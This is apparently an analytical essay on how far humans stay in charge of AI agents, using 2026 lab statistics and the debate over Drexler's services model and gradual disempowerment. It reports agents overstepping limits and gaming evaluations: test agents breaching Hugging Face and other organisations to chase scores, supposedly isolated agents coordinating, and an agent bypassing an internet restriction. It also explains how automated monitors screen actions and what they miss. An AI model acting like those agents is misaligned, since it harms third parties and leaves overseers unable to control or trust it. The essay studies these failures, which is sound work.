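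The agents' working hours are weaker evidence of a transfer than they appear. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that this figure measures running time and doesn't mean each researcher has three extra colleagues. Use was also uneven: the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, while those of the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. According to Fortune (2026), a few people seem comfortable running many agents, and most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. A company average can therefore obscure the difference between two jobs, one much like programming and the other much like managing a department.

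How a laboratory divides its computing power is another sign of what it has decided to pursue. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. People presumably set those budgets, but the percentages do not show how much AI advice they had.

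### Approving, interrupting and reading

Outside the laboratories, the broadest evidence comes from users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

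Planning here includes deciding what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. It therefore combines the principal's choice of goal with part of the contractor's work, and we can't tell from the 70% figure how much of each the users kept. Claude made the other 30% of planning decisions, and some of those may have been about what counts as done. The classifier also gives every decision the same weight, so naming a product feature counts as much as deciding whether to build it.

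In a typical session, the user prompted the agent about four times, and the agent took around ten actions after each prompt, or roughly forty in total. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of the execution.

People directed the agent better when they knew the subject. Anthropic rated the expertise users showed in each task, which didn't have to include programming skill; an accountant who has never written code can be an expert on what a reconciliation program must do. Novices got about five actions and 600 words of output per prompt, while experts got 12 actions and 3,200 words.

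Researchers could verify success, for instance through passing tests, in only 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of them, while everyone else did so in 5% to 7%. Lawyers, managers and scientists did nearly as well at coding tasks as software engineers. So people who lose their role as programmers can still be good principals if they understand the problem, and a working understanding provides most of the benefit.

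These comparisons adjust for the kind of work and its estimated value, but experts may still differ from novices in other ways. The classifier's expertise rating also depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which is hard to separate from how well the session went.

The study leaves out sessions in which no person takes part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of the activity. The 70% therefore covers only sessions in which a person took part. Anthropic reported a similar split in its economic index for January 2026. Just over half of the use of its chat service was collaborative, but automated use dominated when businesses connected their own software to Claude. Where a company has built Claude into its software, a person may have made the planning decisions once, months earlier.

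According to a summary on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* page, another Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code perform every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rises to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so in Drexler's terms they move from participating to monitoring.

The extra interruptions may be a sign of careful attention, though users can only interrupt what they notice. The interruptions may also result from the change of method, because users who have switched off approval requests have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, instead of refusing it when asked.

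On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions involve users in choices they might have missed, but the model determines which choices they see. If training made a model ask less often, its users might consider that an improvement.

A study that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows that human attention had become scarce inside the company. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If people answered instantly, such a session would take a fifth of the time. An idle agent costs little, though, so an employee with several sessions open may sensibly leave most of them waiting. The share of sessions that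 consisted of setting up, directing or supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

The Russian news site iXBT reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take some teams more than half the working week. Those teams must spend that time, slow the agents down or accept work that nobody has read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had already reported in June that human code review was the constraint on the company's output. Anthropic's study used hiring records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews, but the company adopted agents while growing very fast, so the study can't separate the effects of the agents from those of growth.

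### Who accepts the result

People can decide fairly easily whether to accept code, because they can run it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested a harder task by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model, run on one of the papers as a check, did similarly.

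Two papers illustrate the problem more than they measure it. The judges had also answered the same questions in their own way and might have been hard to please. But the agents failed at a different point from the one METR's tests measure. They could do the work, and an organisation that checked whether their programs ran would have counted two successes, but people who cared about the question didn't think the work had answered it.

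### Agents that exceeded their tasks

These figures all concern agents that did more or less what they were asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them.

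This is a problem for the safety argument behind the services model, because the agents had been given only a limited task. Shah had noted in 2019 that a bounded system could still have reasons to gain access or resources if they helped with the task before it ended. These agents were apparently pursuing only a test score, and breaking into another company looked useful for getting one, so limiting the task did not limit the means.

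It also took people some time to act. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On the 20th, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then shut down the service that runs agents during training and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The people in charge had the power to stop the work, but they didn't know they had a reason to until a week after the attack ended.

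Anthropic had this problem too. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anthropic later said it had halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Software does much of the everyday work of stopping agents, without involving people. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software screens each action before an agent takes it, and it blocked about 21,000 actions in more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A separate system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 of them a week for further automated review. Mint reports that about 50 of those reach a person.

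People set up these monitors and can change them, so the screening carries out a human policy. The low rate of blocked actions doesn't prove that the agents behave well, because it leaves out whatever the software missed. One person can read 50 cases a week properly, which is better than asking her to approve a billion actions, but she depends on software to pick the right cases.

### What a pause stops

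On 7 August, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its most capable model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted Astra to more secure computers. The computing power used to train and test Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Those percentages imply that, of every 100 units of computing in these workloads, Astra-class models had been using about 25 and the others about 75. The restriction took about 15 units away from Astra, and researchers used 13 of them for something else. The people in charge had decided that one line of work was too risky, and the restriction reduced it as they had asked, but the laboratory's total computing in these workloads stayed at 98% of its previous level. Whether that counts as a slowdown depends on whether they wanted to stop work on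 one model or stop the wider AI race.

A broader halt followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

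Shelving the model is the better example of human control because people acted before customers had it. OpenAI also gave up a product while its rivals were releasing new models almost every month, which supports Drexler's expectation that senior decision makers can keep control of the largest choices under competitive pressure. The earlier pauses support it less, because they show only that leaders will stop their agents after an embarrassing failure. They are little evidence of what leaders would do if the agents were quietly exceeding their tasks and making money.

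The people who used Astra had no part in these decisions. The same few executives also judge when the danger has passed. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Anthropic has written down some conditions that call for stronger precautions, including a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took her colleagues' November findings to show that Anthropic had probably already crossed that threshold. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

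## Individual human principals and humanity's collective control

People were in charge of the agents that OpenAI paused in 2026, but only a few people. "Humans stay in charge" can mean at least three things:

- **Personal control:** every AI system answers to some person, who sets its goals and can stop it.
- **Concentrated control:** a few people direct most of the systems.
- **Collective control:** people in general can change where things are heading if enough of them object.

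Personal control guarantees neither collective control nor concentrated control. Imagine forty fishing boats on a lake, each sailed by software and owned by a different person, who sets the catch and can call the boat back to harbour. If every owner expects the others to keep fishing, they will all keep fishing, and the lake will be empty in ten years, which none of them wants. The owners have complete personal control, but they have collective control only if they can agree on a limit and enforce it. If one owner buys the other thirty-nine boats, she has concentrated control and can save the fish, but the village depends on her wanting to save them.

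Collective control here means humanity's power to prevent outcomes that everybody dislikes. It can't mean that AI serves a single goal shared by all of humanity. Drexler points out that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several AI systems, and the same is true of people. Suppose three villagers rank the possible rules for fishing in their lake from best to worst. The first ranks them ban, quota, free fishing; the second ranks them quota, free fishing, ban; and the third ranks them free fishing, ban, quota. Majorities then prefer the ban to the quota, the quota to free fishing, and free fishing to the ban, so the village has no consistent preference to follow. It could still prevent an outcome that everybody dislikes, such as an empty lake.

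### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose collective control without any AI system rebelling. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critical study of such scenarios, contrasts them with the older kind in which AI systems rapidly seize control. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People can vote and choose what to buy, but they can also back up their demands by withholding their labour or consent.
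2. AI can take over more and more of these roles, so institutions come to need people less.
3. Institutions compete, and those that hand more work to AI and spend less on people tend to grow at the expense of the rest.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People with less economic power have less political influence, for example, and can then do less to protect their incomes.
5. People could therefore lose most of their influence even if each AI system does what its operator wants.

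Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They think humanity's loss of control could be permanent and could even lead to extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss.

States that live on natural resources provide some evidence for the claim about dependence. A government with enough oil money needs little from its taxpayers, and many such governments give their citizens little say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Norway, however, became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. The institutions a country has when its government stops depending on its citizens therefore matter too.

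*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and isn't caused by any single event. Its flowchart is simpler than the full argument, showing only that AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities. A guaranteed income from the state would break that chain, but it wouldn't give people back their leverage, since a state can pay everyone without needing anything from them in return.

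*Why do we need social singularity?* observes that accounts of this kind all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people who are losing their jobs still have votes for a while and might use them to interrupt the advance.

### A hundred companies with human owners

An example from an online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment* shows how competition puts pressure on a company that keeps its human staff. Two companies each spend $10,000 a month on labour. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, and the other employs ten AI workers. If an AI worker produces as much as a person, the first company gets the output of six workers and the second gets the output of ten for the same money. Investors prefer the second company, it cuts its prices, and the company with the human employee closes.

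Now suppose there are a hundred such companies, each with a human owner who can switch off her AI systems at any time. If one owner replaces her staff with AI, her company gains 10 units of profit, but every company, including hers, loses 0.2 units from lower sales because people without wages buy less. Whatever the other owners do, she is 9.8 units better off if she replaces her staff. If all hundred owners do it, each gains 10 units and loses 100 × 0.2 = 20, so each ends up 10 units worse off than if nobody had.

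Every AI system in this example is obedient, and every owner uses her power sensibly. Each owner can stop her own systems, but she would lose 9.8 units and change almost nothing for anyone else.

People have usually dealt with problems like this by passing a law that binds everybody, and all hundred owners would vote for one here. But suppose the companies come to sell mostly to one another, so that each replacement costs every company only 0.05 units. Each owner then gains 10 and loses 5, so no owner has a selfish reason to support the law, and only the former employees still want it. In this model, the owners were allies of everyone else because their companies depended on human customers.

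### Would the owners let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic guesses that gradual disempowerment scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, because the convincing versions seem to require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

Other critics explain why the people at the top wouldn't lose power. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, and they can ask AI advisers how a proposed arrangement would affect it. They can then vote against any that would take it away, without having to coordinate with anyone. They can even let AI make all the business decisions, as long as they still decide who spends the profits.

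A defender of the argument answered with an example of two competing groups. The people in group A ask their AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and the people in group B ask for the same thing on the condition that they stay in charge. The defender predicted that group A would survive but that its people would no longer be in power.

One critic replied that group B's condition needn't put it at much of a disadvantage. If B's AI is aligned, it can compete just as hard as A's and still leave the final use of the resources to people. The critic then worked through a case in which alignment does delay B. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. B spends one month making its AI safe, which works half the time. It now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability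 of 2/6, so it wins with its people still in charge in 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases. Without the delay, it would win about half the time.

The critic classed this as an alignment failure rather than gradual disempowerment, and thought B would be set back only once. If the two groups grow equally fast, a single month's delay leaves B at the same fraction of A's size forever. But if keeping people in charge makes B lose 1% relative to A every month, B will be about 30% of A's size after ten years (0.99^120) and 9% after twenty.

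The problem could recur with each new AI successor. The defender imagined an AI that honestly tells its owners it can build a more competitive successor with a 90% chance of being aligned. Owners who fear losing to a rival may accept. If they accept seven such offers, and the risks are independent, the chance that every successor is aligned is 0.9^7, or 48%, even though the original AI did nothing wrong. The owners can avoid this by insisting on better odds, but only if they can wait while someone checks without losing to a rival.

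Even if the critics are right about owners, they are mostly defending concentrated control, a position that one participant in the debate summed up as most people losing control and some people keeping it. The critic who analyzed the race between the groups had already said that the typical person shouldn't find it reassuring. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what happens to people without shares or a board seat.

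*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might handle difficult problems better, giving people more effective control over their situation. Refusing to hand over decisions could therefore be a grave mistake. This is a good argument against treating every handover as a loss, but it leaves open whom the AI is aligned with, and an AI that perfectly serves the owner of the forty boats might do little for the village.

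The same critic asks whether people could respond to problems as they emerge. They probably could respond to unemployment, which is easy to notice. It would be harder to notice that strikes and votes no longer put pressure on anyone, since people find that out by striking or voting.

### Living on shares and taxes

People who no longer earn wages might live on investments or on a tax on AI companies. Both depend on a state that protects property and collects taxes. Critics reply that property already depends on the state, and that ordinary people could have AI advisers as good as anyone's. But workers who lose their savings today can keep working. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing to eat if she loses her pension.

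The state can also collect money in someone's name without letting that person decide anything. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in how their customs money was spent, but the present king has practically none. Defenders of the argument cite him as an example of how formal power can outlast real power.

Another reader objected that kings hadn't lost their power subtly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully, knowing what had happened to others. On this reading, AI systems would have to overthrow some governments before others surrendered, which is closer to the traditional story of an AI takeover.

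The objection is fair about the bloodshed, but the history also supports the claim about dependence. Charles had ruled without Parliament for eleven years, and he recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war. He wouldn't have needed to recall it if he'd had an AI army and a tax on data centres.

Ownership may not protect people's opinions either. Defenders of the argument point out that anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money can already influence some of the richest people in the world. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it will help shape what they want. One critic, more hopeful, suggested that AI could cheaply make content that is nearly as engaging as content can be. Groups that spoke for human interests could then compete even if they funded only 1% of all content. People would still have to find those groups' content among everything else.

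### Many systems that are not one agent

None of these scenarios requires the AI systems to act as a single agent, so Drexler's argument that competing services don't form one wouldn't rule them out. He adds in the same section of his report (section 6) that interacting rational agents need not reach even Pareto optimality. They can end up with one outcome even though another would be better for some of them and worse for none.

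That describes the hundred companies, which all end up with less profit than they could have had. When a collection of systems has no common aim, it can't plot against people, but there is also no common aim for people to correct.

Connected services could still start to behave like an agent by accident. In section 14.8, Drexler explains that there is no clear boundary between maximising a goal and reacting in ways that "blind evolution" has shaped. He recommends research on designing stable, reliable and transparent combinations of services, and on what sort of systems might start to behave like agents. He thinks agents that people deliberately build to maximise money would be particularly difficult to deal with.

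He also expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, so that researchers will learn from them as they go. This should help with interactions that cause visible failures. In the example of the hundred companies, though, every service works as intended, so an engineer looking for faults wouldn't find any.

Section 34 concerns who owns the services. Drexler writes that AI research was spread across many independent groups and could stay that way once automated. But if progress accelerates and the leading group keeps its tools to itself, it could pull far ahead of the others. The work would divide into tasks the same way in either case, so the model fits whether one company owns ten thousand bounded services or ten thousand companies own one each. Drexler sees possible advantages in both arrangements, since centralised capabilities are easier to control and dispersed ones can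 make institutions more interdependent and more transparent to one another.

The services model is therefore compatible with both concentrated and dispersed control. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by an admirer who has read Drexler for more than a decade, lists important questions he says little about, including economic concentration and how a world like the one he describes might go badly wrong. Very large models make concentration a more pressing question, because only a few companies can afford them.

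### Whom competition protects

Drexler's best argument that competition offers protection concerns security. Bostrom warned that a superintelligent system might have "superpowers", abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler points out that, by this definition, only one agent can have a given superpower at a time, so a brilliant hacker doesn't have one if many defenders are equally skilled.

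Drexler proposes that people prepare before any dangerous agent appears. AI teams would design attacks and defences against each other in simulations that favour the attacker. People would then build the defences that held up, with far more resources than any attacker could gather, and use these defences to watch for and stop physical threats. He thinks people who had prepared this way could live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share their values.

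If people prepare in time, this is a fairly strong answer to the danger of a single hostile system. It doesn't help with the hundred companies, because they attack nobody, and an impartial security service would protect their property while they continued operating.

Competition can also protect people as customers, because a client who dislikes one service can choose another. But in the services model the client may be software. Suppose an orchestrator manages a retired woman's pension, electricity and medical appointments. The services compete for the orchestrator's business, so they improve at whatever it selects for, which might be price, speed or how rarely she complains. She no longer chooses among the services and can only replace the orchestrator. That works if she can recognise a better one and the alternatives aren't all versions of the same model.

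She also needs money for rent. Landlords compete for tenants who can pay, so someone who can't pay gets no offers, however many landlords there are.

Competing AI systems could also give people some new powers. The woman could ask a rival orchestrator to audit hers, or to find the thousands of other customers with the same complaint and help them organise. Help with organising would strengthen collective control, because organising is hard today.

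A participant in the debate over *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that good representatives would be enough, and compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have honest human advocates, but all the important business takes place between humans in the city, some of whom want the forest. The advocates might win some cases, but how many would depend on the city's laws, which the monkeys have no part in making.

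### Whose authority?

Drexler predicts that "senior human decision makers" will keep their authority over strategy, but most people are never among them. The prediction would come true even under a dictator who made every large decision personally and used AI for everything else.

One way other people influence those at the top is by doing the integration. Suppose a president wants a list of everyone who attended a protest. Today, the president needs clerks to request the phone records, analysts to match them with photographs, and police officers to check the addresses. Some of these people will refuse or work slowly, and one may call a newspaper. If services do all of this, the president can get the list by typing a request, without these people's cooperation.

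A bounded service has no goals of its own that could conflict with its client's. This makes it safer for the client, but it also removes the informal check that human staff provide because they can refuse. Automating the work of combining services can therefore give a senior decision maker more power and leave everyone else with less. Developers could train services to refuse unlawful requests, as a good official would, but whoever writes and changes the rules for refusing would then hold part of the decision maker's authority.

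A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* saw a dilemma in how governments would use AI. If the systems serve the state as an institution, officials may approve whatever the systems propose, leaving no person with much real power. If they serve the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship, which the defender expected both citizens and the state to resist. A critic asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first problem and adjust the systems' goals, and why AI serving the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

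A middle course is to have a government's AI systems answer to several bodies that can check one another, such as a parliament, the courts and an elected president. Human officials already work under similar arrangements. This approach would preserve collective control as long as voters could still replace the people in those bodies.

Drexler relies partly on the powerful. He asks whether, on the path to a secure world, the interests of "powerful, risk-averse actors" can align well enough to produce outcomes that most people approve of. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* explains that his strategy starts from the view that many possible futures are better for everyone than the present, and that an arms race is a bad bet for all sides. He therefore wants to shape conditions so that those in power will push toward good outcomes for their own reasons. If he is right about the options, a few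 people who controlled most AI systems would have little to gain from treating everyone else badly, but everyone else would still need some way to object if they did.
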